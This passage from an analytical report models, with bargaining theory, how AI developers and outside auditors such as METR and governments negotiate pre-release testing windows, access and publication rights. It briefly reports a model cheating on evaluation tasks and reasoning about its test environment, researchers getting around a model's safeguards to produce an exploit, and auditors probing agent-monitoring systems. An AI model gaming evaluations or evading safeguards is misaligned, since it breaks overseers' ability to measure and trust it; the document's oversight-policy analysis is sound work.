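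The developer's schedule seems to have determined how much time auditors had in some of these cases. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released it a week later. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

Claude Opus 4.6 is the most revealing case, because Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment in the time it had. Apollo received a first version of the model on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight full working days with the second version, and it has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest. It declined because it expected the experiments it had in mind to take a long time to develop. Anthropic launched without the assessment and reported Apollo's decision in the system card.

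The basic version of the bargaining model assumes that the developer can't release without a deal. Anthropic could release without a finished assessment from Apollo, but it still had outside testing because the British and American institutes had both tested Anthropic's AI model. Releasing without one auditor's verdict probably hurts a developer much less than releasing with no outside testing.

Information about the newest models is incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks on AI systems, as a partner in testing the model's robustness. METR's list of its evaluations doesn't include GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4, but it also leaves out METR's reviews of three Claude Mythos models, so the list is weak evidence that METR had no access to GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

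### Comparing the windows with the predictions

The basic version of the model gives a window of 17.5 working days. If the developer can release without an audit and values that option at 0.70 on the scale used earlier, the window is 9.5 days. METR's two windows of 10 days are close to the second figure, but both predictions depend on illustrative numbers: the discount factors, the range of 5 to 20 days and the value of an unaudited release.

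Other assumptions also lead to a 10-day window, which gives the auditor 5 of the 15 disputed days, or one third. The version with an outside option produces this split if an unaudited release is worth 0.67 to the developer. The basic version produces it if the auditor loses about twice as much as the developer by waiting. The window is also 10 days under the original discount factors if the developer would never accept more than 11 days. The length of the window alone can't show which of these assumptions is right.

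The UK institute's three days with Opus 4.6 fall below the example's range, which assumed that no auditor would see any point in fewer than five. If the range starts at 3 days instead, the basic version of the model still gives about 17 days, and the version with an outside option gives about 8. The model can produce a three-day window, the developer's best outcome in that range, if the developer would be just as happy to launch without the institute's tests.

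One audit, METR's evaluation of GPT-5, does come close to the basic prediction. According to the list, METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, which is 17 working days counting both dates. But METR had only a week with GPT-4.5 earlier that year, and the published dates don't show why OpenAI gave it three times as long with GPT-5.

The model also predicts that windows will shrink as the race to release intensifies, if developers can release without an audit. METR's windows show no steady decline. It had one week for GPT-4.5, three for GPT-5, and two each for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. These data can neither confirm nor refute the prediction, because they cover only five audits at two developers and don't include a measure of how hard each developer was racing.

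The windows may not have been negotiated separately. METR published its summaries of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, and both windows were exactly 10 days. In the model, the window would normally differ between two launches if one were more urgent, so 10 days looks more like a standard term that the two sides reuse. It is also exactly half of the EU's 20 days, which might be a coincidence, though many people in bargaining experiments chose an equal split whatever their costs of delay.

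### What the auditors could see

Five evaluations that METR reported in 2026 show how depth of access has developed. Three of them concern Claude Mythos, the version of Anthropic's strongest models that goes to vetted users. It has the same weights as Claude Fable, the version available to everyone, but looser safeguards.

For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) had API access and a small amount of additional information from Anthropic. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but didn't find one. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

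Less than three months later, METR had much more information. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests of ability), answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks how AI is changing Anthropic's research. METR could also read the model's reasoning as it worked. A footnote mentions another source that made METR more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities, but METR couldn't disclose it. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again had questionnaire answers and an interview with a researcher.

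OpenAI provided a similar mixture for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, which appears to mean without the usual safeguards. METR could read the raw chain of thought, and saw the model reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also supplied instructions for running the model as a coding agent, answers to a questionnaire, other benchmark scores, and reports of the model misbehaving inside the company.

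| Model | Window | Depth of access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not stated | API; a little extra information | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | API, raw chain of thought, "railfree" version; questionnaire, benchmark scores, incident reports | OpenAI reviews and approves |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 working days | API with visible reasoning; 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire, interview | Anthropic may edit; METR signs off |
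| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 working days | API; METR ran five tasks | Anthropic may edit; METR signs off |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR's observations date from 23 September, before the November release | API; questionnaire, interview | Anthropic may edit; METR signs off |

Developers have conceded some depth of access, but mostly by sharing information. METR tested all five models through an API. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, the information about Mythos 5.1 was approaching Access Level 2, while METR's access to the model itself was still close to Access Level 1.

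The extra information mattered a great deal because METR's own tests were giving less definite answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some attempts, which made METR's main measurement of it unreliable. Discarding those attempts didn't help, because the estimate was then 71 hours with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of others.

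METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and on background trends, supplemented by a few tests of its own. This arrangement gives an auditor more information than it could gather alone, but makes it more dependent on what the developer chooses to show it. METR said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Under Brundage and colleagues' strict definition of an audit, 212 scores supplied by the developer are only a starting point.

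### Who controls the text

The auditors have conceded more on publication than on any other term, at least formally. OpenAI kept the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For the Anthropic models in September and November, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

This procedure resembles alternating offers. METR's draft is the first offer, Anthropic's edits are the reply, and METR can accept the result or refuse to sign. The timing also suits the auditor better than bargaining after a release would. The summary of Mythos 5.1 appeared in the system card that Anthropic published at launch, so the two sides presumably settled the wording while Anthropic was still preparing to launch. But METR's threat to refuse is fairly weak because, as Apollo's decision showed, Anthropic can report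 that an auditor gave no assessment and launch on schedule.

Anthropic's system card includes remarks from METR that a company might have preferred to leave out. METR found Mythos 5.1 particularly good at a contest in training a small language model quickly, and added that Anthropic might have trained the model specifically for such tasks. METR also suspected that Anthropic's technical staff had overestimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview, a previous model, when they put it at around fourfold in an earlier survey.

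These remarks don't show that Anthropic would publish anything an auditor wrote. The doubt about the survey is reassuring to anyone worried that AI is dangerously speeding up AI research, and METR's overall findings agreed with Anthropic's judgement that the model hadn't crossed its danger threshold. A right to edit matters most when an auditor concludes that a developer is wrong about a serious risk, and these summaries contain no example of that.

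In a review that wasn't tied to a release, the developer again held broader rights than it used. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three METR reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments without altering their conclusions. They expected different terms in future. A few weeks later, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

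An unused veto can still affect what an auditor writes, just as rounds that never take place affect the split in the bargaining model. An auditor who expects a developer to remove a sentence may leave it out of the draft. METR said that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, which is reassuring about what happened to the draft, but METR may still have been cautious while writing it.

### Did auditors trade days for information?

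METR had much more information for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, but still only half of the EU's 20 days. It could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, although its report doesn't state how long it had access.

Short testing windows with better access are roughly what the bargaining model predicts when the two sides negotiate several terms together. The developer can send benchmark scores or let the auditor read the AI model's reasoning without delaying the launch, but an extra week of testing might delay it.

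The publication terms fit the earlier example less well. In that example, the developer conceded publication completely before it gave up any days, but OpenAI and Anthropic have kept much of the control over it. They may care more about publication than the developer in the example did.

Suppose the developer puts 50 of its 100 points on publication, 40 on the window and 10 on depth of access. The auditor puts 50 on depth, 30 on publication and 20 on the window. An unaudited release is worth 70 points to the developer, and the auditor makes the first offer. The auditor asks for full depth, which gives it 50 points and takes only 10 from the developer. The developer can lose another 20 points before it would prefer an unaudited release. The auditor gains 12 points if it takes these from publication, compared with 10 from the window. The two sides therefore agree on full depth, 40 per cent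 of the publication range and the minimum window of 5 days.

This is fairly close to the terms METR obtained in the second half of 2026. But other weights lead to other deals, and it is easy to find weights that fit once the terms are known. The match would be stronger evidence if someone had measured what the two sides care about before they negotiated, or if either side had said it accepted fewer days in return for more information.

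The example also treats depth of access and publication as separate terms, while METR's agreement with OpenAI links them. METR can freely publish the parts of its evaluation that use only information that is now public, but the more OpenAI shares in confidence, the more of METR's reasoning OpenAI may be able to block from publication.

METR defends this kind of arrangement in principle. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and that it is reasonable for them to check a report for sensitive material. A developer will probably show more to an auditor who can't repeat it. On this view, METR got the information in exchange for part of its freedom to publish, rather than for days of testing.

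The review of Mythos 5 is harder to explain as a trade. METR had little extra information, used a minimal set of tasks and said it needed more time. Its summary doesn't give the length of the window or the publication terms, so the case can't refute the prediction that a hurried developer concedes, but it comes closer to refuting it than the other cases do.

### Other reasons for a short window

All of this assumes that short windows reflect bargaining, but the developer may have no finished model to hand over until shortly before the launch. An auditor that starts sooner has to test an earlier version, as METR did with GPT-4.5. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the UK institute found a substantial gap in ability between the early version of Mythos Preview that it first reviewed and the final one.

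Late versions can't explain every case. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on 9 November. That left more than 30 working days, enough for a full 20-day window after METR had finished. METR had tested an early version, so a second round of testing would have had some value.

METR had other work at Anthropic during those weeks and may have preferred it. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. An auditor who can see internal evidence about several models may reasonably not want another two weeks of API access to one of them.

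A late version is also partly the developer's choice. A company could finish a model, give auditors 20 days with it and then launch. If it instead schedules the launch for two weeks after the final version is ready, it has in effect fixed the release date, which makes the auditor the side that loses more by waiting, as in the earlier calculation. The explanation based on late versions is therefore more compatible with the bargaining model than it first appears.

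A shortage of staff is a more independent explanation. METR published its summaries of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and its observations on Mythos 5.2 are dated 23 September. METR does this work unpaid, so each extra day uses its own money and people. Perhaps Anthropic would have agreed to 15 days, but METR could use only 10.

An auditor can run out of sufficiently hard tests before its access ends. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early Mythos Preview in March 2026, also in a limited window. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Running the same tasks for another week would do little to narrow that interval. After testing Mythos 5, METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find the limit of the model's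 abilities by testing alone. It can do much of that work before a developer hands over a model.

METR's new funding may soon make it easier to separate these explanations. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If a lack of staff was keeping access windows short, they should lengthen as METR hires. If they stay at 10 days, the limit probably comes from the developers or from METR's own preferences. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release isn't an adequate way to manage AI risk, so it may spend the money on other work.

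METR has already found staff for longer projects. In two exercises published in 2026, its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee did the work at Anthropic, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did it at OpenAI. METR doesn't present either exercise as a pre-release model test. Although there are only two cases, they suggest that auditors can get, and use, more time when no release is pending.

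The published windows might also be unrepresentative. The compiled list includes only audits with a reported duration, and its compiler warns that many others had no reported duration. This could bias the figures in either direction, because developers have more reason to mention generous windows, while auditors have more reason to mention short ones, which excuse the limits of their results. METR's remark that it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week seems to be a caveat of this kind.

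Even a complete list of access windows would leave out the offers that one side refused. Suppose METR asked for 20 days with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic offered 5, and they settled on 10. Or suppose Anthropic offered 20 days and METR said that 10 would do. The system card would give the same figure in both cases, although METR would have conceded twice as much as Anthropic in the first and nothing in the second. A developer and an auditor could show how they reached the final terms by publishing their opening positions as well.

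## Do governments that can delay a release obtain better terms?

METR and Apollo Research can't stop a launch, but a government sometimes can, because a law allows it or because the developer is afraid to release without its approval. If auditors get short windows because developers can release without the auditors' approval, a government with blocking power should get more than METR's 10 working days.

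In the running example, an unaudited release is worth 0.70 to the developer, which limits the window to 9.5 days. The power to block a release makes going unaudited less attractive, even if the government would use it only occasionally. The table below gives the window for different probabilities that the government blocks a release when there is no deal. In the middle column, a block is worth 0 to the developer, the same as a 20-day window. In the last column, it is worth −1, because recalling a product that customers already rely on could hurt the developer far more than a long audit.

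| Chance of a block if there is no deal | Window if a block is worth 0 to the developer | Window if a block is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 10% | 10.6 days | 12.1 days |
| 20% | 11.6 days | 14.6 days |
| 30% | 12.7 days | 17.2 days |
| 50% | 14.8 days | 17.7 days |

If a block would be very damaging to the developer, a one-in-three chance of it is enough to restore the full 17.7 days the auditor would get if the developer couldn't release without a deal.

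The developer must also expect that a deal will make a block less likely. If the government is as likely to block a model it has tested as one it has not, granting access does not protect the developer, and the window stays at 9.5 days.

### The American order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a model to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help select. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order may not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

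Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, roughly twice METR's window and close to the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. But 30 days is the maximum under the American order, while the EU's figure is a minimum. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, an earlier draft of the order proposed a mandatory 90-day review, and Trump rejected the draft on 21 May over concerns that it could weaken America's lead in AI.

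Even so, 30 days would be a large improvement for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had about a week each with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some improvement was probably coming anyway, since the center was already expanding its voluntary agreements with developers a month before the order (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

### Two models off the market

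Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration halted access to two models without a licensing law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The US government had access to Fable 5 before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before release. The government acted because it later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. Their method led Fable 5 to identify several software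 flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

The block therefore wasn't a penalty for refusing an audit, and another developer could conclude that granting access offers little protection. Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

The talks that followed are the closest recorded case to the basic bargaining model. Anthropic couldn't sell either model without the government's agreement and was losing business every day, while the government lost very little by waiting. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and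 lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order to withdraw it.

Anthropic also promised to give the government wider early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. Its technical staff would work alongside the government's testers, and the company would provide significant computing power for their research and send the government its reports on misuse before publishing them. No private auditor is known to have obtained a similar package for pre-release tests.

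The bargaining model predicts concessions of this kind, but the episode is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic presents the promises as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint work, so it might have made some of them anyway. It also hasn't said how many days the government will get. The dispute itself was about whether the safeguards were good enough, not how much access a tester should have.

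Even a block with a weak legal basis may give a government leverage over a developer. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully require approval before release without a statute to support it, and that the courts would soon stop an attempt. Export controls rest on existing law, but a developer could still challenge how an official used them. If a court takes three months to rule, a launch that loses 10 per cent of its remaining value each week will have lost about three quarters of its original value by then. A developer in a hurry may therefore settle even if it expects to win.

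Critics disagreed about why the government acted. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were using the model to punish Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration over military uses of Claude. If so, the risk of a block depends on a company's relations with the White House, and better audit access would do little to reduce it.

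### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next developer to face a delay, this time before launch. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release.

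OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. It said publicly that it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the Commerce Department then approved a wide release. The news came on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

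The government obtained extra testing time and in-person access to the developer's experts. How much of the model it could see is unknown, so its access can't be properly compared with METR's. METR could read the model's raw reasoning even though it had no power to block the release, so such power is not the only way to get deeper access.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic acts as an implicit threat to every other developer. He says the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day of OpenAI's preview. However, a White House official told CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)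 that the White House doesn't give approval for companies' releases.

Conner's argument fits the table above, where a fairly small chance of a costly block changes what a developer will accept. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch two weeks after the government forced its main rival to withdraw two models. This timing makes Conner's argument plausible, but OpenAI had also thought it worthwhile to consult the government before the launch, and it may have wanted a good working relationship for other reasons.

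### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework by the August deadline and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies that attended a later White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. The terms of government access therefore also result partly from bargaining, but the three developers negotiated over one framework for many releases.

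Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the White House meetings. The framework covers only closed models with advanced abilities and national security risks. It requires secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees can use the model during a review of up to 30 days. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

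Testing near-final versions would fix one of the main weaknesses of private audits, in which the auditor often tests an early version. The limits on employees could also matter, though Axios doesn't make clear whose employees they cover. If they apply to the developer's own staff, they remove much of the benefit of using the model internally while the government tests it. In the earlier example, an internal benefit worth 0.10 shortened the auditor's window from 17.7 days to 16.4, so removing that benefit would lengthen it again by more than a day.

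Companies submit their models voluntarily, and a source told Axios that they cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This suggests that the government has broader leverage than a rule about releases would give it. A government buys AI systems, controls chip exports and can open investigations, so a developer that refuses a review may worry about much more than one launch.

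Outsiders can't check how the framework works in practice. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September for information about it, including which companies take part and its legal authority (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public didn't know, among other things, which models it covered.

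Secrecy also affects the bargaining, because a developer that doesn't know what leads to a block can't tell how much access would avoid one. It may concede a great deal to be safe, or decide that its concessions make no difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors, while agencies keep the final decision. The independence of the government's own testers is also in question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's renamed testing center to report informally to a White House office.

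### What European law gives the Commission

The European Union has two sources of audit access, and only one depends on the developer finding an auditor. Under the Code of Practice, a developer commits to using independent evaluators before release and to allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can test a model itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act by demanding information, requiring access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

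The Commission's access could be much deeper than any private auditor's. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) describes the rules that the Commission proposed in March 2026. They include access to the model's weights and the systems it runs on, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission could also make the developer turn off any logging that would let the developer follow the tests. This would meet or exceed Charnock and colleagues' Access Level 3.

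Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomes these powers but points out that the draft doesn't set a length for the tests. Uuk wants the length to depend on the model's complexity and risk, with the option of an extension. Leaving the length open helps the Commission because the developer can't wait for the tests to run out of time, but it also lets a cautious official settle for a short evaluation.

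The draft would let the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market in response to a serious risk. Uuk asks for confirmation that this power also covers models already on sale, and objects that it would apply only before formal proceedings begin. None of this requires developers to wait for the Commission's approval before every launch, and the Commission's main threat is to act against a model later.

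The value of that threat depends on how quickly the Commission would act. Suppose an unaudited release is worth 0.70 to the developer, and each week on sale is worth 10 per cent less than the week before. If the Commission is certain to recall the model after 26 weeks, the developer will already have received 94 per cent of the value, and an auditor can get only a 10.2-day window. A recall after 10 weeks raises that to 13.2 days. The American government acted three days after Anthropic's release, and a recall that fast would remove nearly all the value of releasing without an audit.

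Practice after 2 August doesn't yet match the code's 20 days. Anthropic has signed the code, but METR had 10 working days with both Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. This isn't necessarily a breach, because the 20 days apply to most evaluations, not all of them, and Anthropic's staff or another evaluator may have tested the models for longer.

The code's exceptions also give developers a good deal of room to avoid outside evaluators. One covers models no riskier than a model that has already been accepted, so a developer might put its strongest model through the process first and then release weaker ones without outside evaluators. Another covers developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. It could apply quite often because few organisations can test frontier models, though a developer whose poor terms drove evaluators away shouldn't be able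 to cite their refusals as a shortage.

The code gives evaluators better terms once a model is on sale. Developers must then give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most advanced versions, including variants with few safety restrictions. They can't train on the evaluators' work without consent or take legal action against good-faith testing, and they can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The publication rights are much stronger than those in OpenAI's contract with auditors, but they apply only after launch, when the developer no longer has a release at stake.

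The same rights improve the auditor's alternative to a pre-release deal, which is testing the public version. This lengthens the window only if that alternative becomes worth more to the auditor than what the developer already offers.

### A clock on the reviewer

The American order limits the government to 30 days, and any law that requires a review is likely to set some limit, because developers would object to an open-ended delay. The limit's effect depends on what happens when it expires. If the developer can then release the model, the reviewer is in the same weak position as an auditor facing a fixed release date. If the developer must still wait for the reviewer's decision, it keeps a strong reason to cooperate, but officials may feel pressure to finish on time.

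American drug regulation offers evidence on how officials respond to that pressure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide most applications by set dates. If the FDA misses a date, the drug isn't automatically approved, so the agency keeps its full power to block it.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drug approvals bunched shortly before review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning, and 3.3 times the odds of having at least one form dropped by the manufacturer.

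These estimates are very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95 per cent confidence interval for safety withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be small or very large. FDA staff also disputed the data. The comparison may also be biased, because reviewers probably take longer over drugs with doubtful evidence. Those drugs would reach the deadline more often and cause more problems later even if nobody rushed. The study is a good reason to suspect that deadlines lead to worse decisions, but it can't establish how much worse.

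An AI review would be more exposed to this problem in some ways, because thirty days is far shorter than a drug review and testers may need much of that time to adapt their tests to a new model. But an AI developer can change a model's safeguards in days, as Anthropic did with its classifier, whereas a drug company can't change what a drug does to the body. A mistaken approval may therefore be easier to correct for an AI model, provided nobody has copied its weights.

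The GPT-5.6 preview had no published end date. OpenAI hoped for a broad release within weeks, but the center could keep asking questions while OpenAI waited. That put the time pressure on OpenAI, which may help explain why it sent its experts to Washington.

### Proposals for a blocking power in law

Anthropic objected to the June action, but its statement that day supported a government power to stop unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to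 help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period might strengthen auditors' bargaining position as much as the block would. Speeding up a developer's own research is probably one of the most valuable uses of an unreleased model, and Amodei's plan would remove part of that benefit for two or three months. Evaluators already inside the company could work during that time without holding up a launch.

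A law that binds every developer would also reduce the pressure to release, because rivals would have to wait too. Suppose the developer's weekly loss from delay falls from 10 per cent to 5. If the developer can't release without a deal, the auditor then gets 15.9 days instead of 17.7. That is still far more than the 9.5 days it gets when an unaudited release is worth 0.70, so the auditor gains much more from the block than it loses from the developer's greater patience.

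David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. A large developer can spread the cost of audits over a larger business, and may also help write the standards. The August framework partly supports this worry, since three leading developers saw a draft while smaller companies still don't know the thresholds.

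The charge is less convincing as an argument against blocking power itself. Amodei's rules are for frontier developers, and the August framework will probably leave out most companies with less advanced systems. Anthropic also lost 19 days of sales to a government block. The company could still gain from a predictable law, since it has an obvious interest in clear rules after an arbitrary block. But clear rules would also help auditors, because a developer that knows which findings lead to a block has a reason to let someone look for them early.

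Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. These safeguards would make it harder to block a model for political reasons. They could also weaken the government's threat to block a release if a court can suspend the block quickly, so a law would need to let the restriction stand for at least as long as a proper test takes.

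### Better access or a later release?

The American cases show delay much more clearly than they show better audits. Anthropic's customers lost two models for 19 days, and most of OpenAI's waited at least 12 days for GPT-5.6. In return, the government got more testing, staff from the developers and promises of earlier access. These are real gains in the direction the model predicts. But the developers made these concessions just after Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed officials, and that alone may have made the developers want more government testing.

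Britain offers a partial comparison. The UK AI Security Institute can't block a release, and Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 beforehand, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But Anthropic could also have refused because the White House wanted to review American models first, as Stan (2026) describes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

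The government's terms have produced little public information for anyone else to use. The most specific public result from its tests of Fable 5 is Anthropic's report that the center's researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". METR has to let developers review its text, but it publishes its methods, its doubts and many of its numbers. A government that keeps its findings private may make a release safer without giving customers or rival researchers more reason to trust it.

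There is also no sign that private auditors have gained from the government's power. METR had 10 working days with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Both models were released after the White House finished a framework that allows for 30 calendar days of government testing. If Anthropic submitted them for the full period, it could have given METR access for the same 30 days without delaying either launch.

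## What changes when each side holds information the other lacks?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed complete information, meaning that neither side knows anything relevant that the other doesn't, but real audit talks are far from this. For example, only Anthropic knows whether it would have minded giving METR those extra days, and only METR knows whether it had the staff to use them.

Neither side knows what the audit will find, but the developer knows its true release date, how much it would lose from a week of delay, and how the model did in its own tests. It can hide its date or announce one it doesn't mean to keep, and the experiments on revealing deadlines don't show which policy serves it best. The auditor knows how many people it can spare, how many good tests it has ready, and how bad the terms would have to be before it walked away.

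### A developer that may be hurried or patient

Rubinstein addressed private information in his 1985 paper "A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences". In the model, both players know how impatient the first player is. The second player is one of two kinds, and only that player knows which.

In the running example, where the developer can't release without a deal, suppose each week of delay leaves the deal worth 98 per cent of its previous value to the auditor. For the developer, the figure is 90 per cent if it is hurried and 98 per cent if it is patient. An auditor that knew which kind it faced and made the first offer would get 17.7 days of access from a hurried developer and 12.6 from a patient one. Suppose instead that the auditor doesn't know, and considers the two equally likely.

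Asking for 17.7 days won't work. If the auditor took a refusal as proof of patience, a hurried developer could refuse and propose 12.4 days a week later. That would give it half the disputed range, worth 45 per cent after the loss from a week's delay, compared with 15 per cent if it accepts. The auditor has to ask for few enough days that a hurried developer does at least as well by accepting as by pretending to be patient.

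Let x be the share of the range that the auditor first asks for, and y the share it gets from a counter-offer if the developer refuses. A hurried developer must be just willing to accept at once:

1 − x = 0.90·(1 − y)

The counter-offer must also be just good enough for an auditor that could repeat its first request instead. Repeating it would bring x a week later if the developer is hurried, and y a week after that if it is patient:

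y = 0.98·(0.5·x + 0.5·0.98·y)

The solution is x = 0.66 and y = 0.62. The auditor asks for 14.9 days, and a hurried developer accepts. A patient developer refuses and, a week later, offers 14.3 days, which the auditor accepts. The patient developer loses 2 per cent of the deal's value by waiting but gains more than that from the shorter window. For a hurried developer, the gain and the loss would be equal.

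| Chance that the developer is hurried | Auditor's first request | Patient developer's counter-offer |
|---|---|---|
| 33% or less | 12.6 days | None, since both kinds accept |
| 50% | 14.9 days | 14.3 days |
| 75% | 16.6 days | 16.2 days |
| 90% | 17.3 days | 17.0 days |

If the auditor thinks a developer is equally likely to be hurried or patient, this uncertainty saves a hurried developer nearly three days of audit access. It makes a patient developer worse off, because that developer agrees to 14.3 days after a week's delay when it could have agreed to 12.6 days immediately by proving its patience. A patient developer would therefore be willing to open its accounts if the auditor could trust them.

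These figures are less secure than the earlier ones. Rubinstein got a single equilibrium only by restricting what a player may conclude from an unexpected move, and without such restrictions there are many. For instance, an auditor that took every unusual counter-offer as a sign of panic could lead both kinds of developer to make the usual one.

### Delay as evidence of strength

In Rubinstein's game, a refusal always delays bargaining by one round. "Strategic Delay in Bargaining" (1987), by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, lets bargainers choose how long to wait before replying, so the length of the wait can become a signal.

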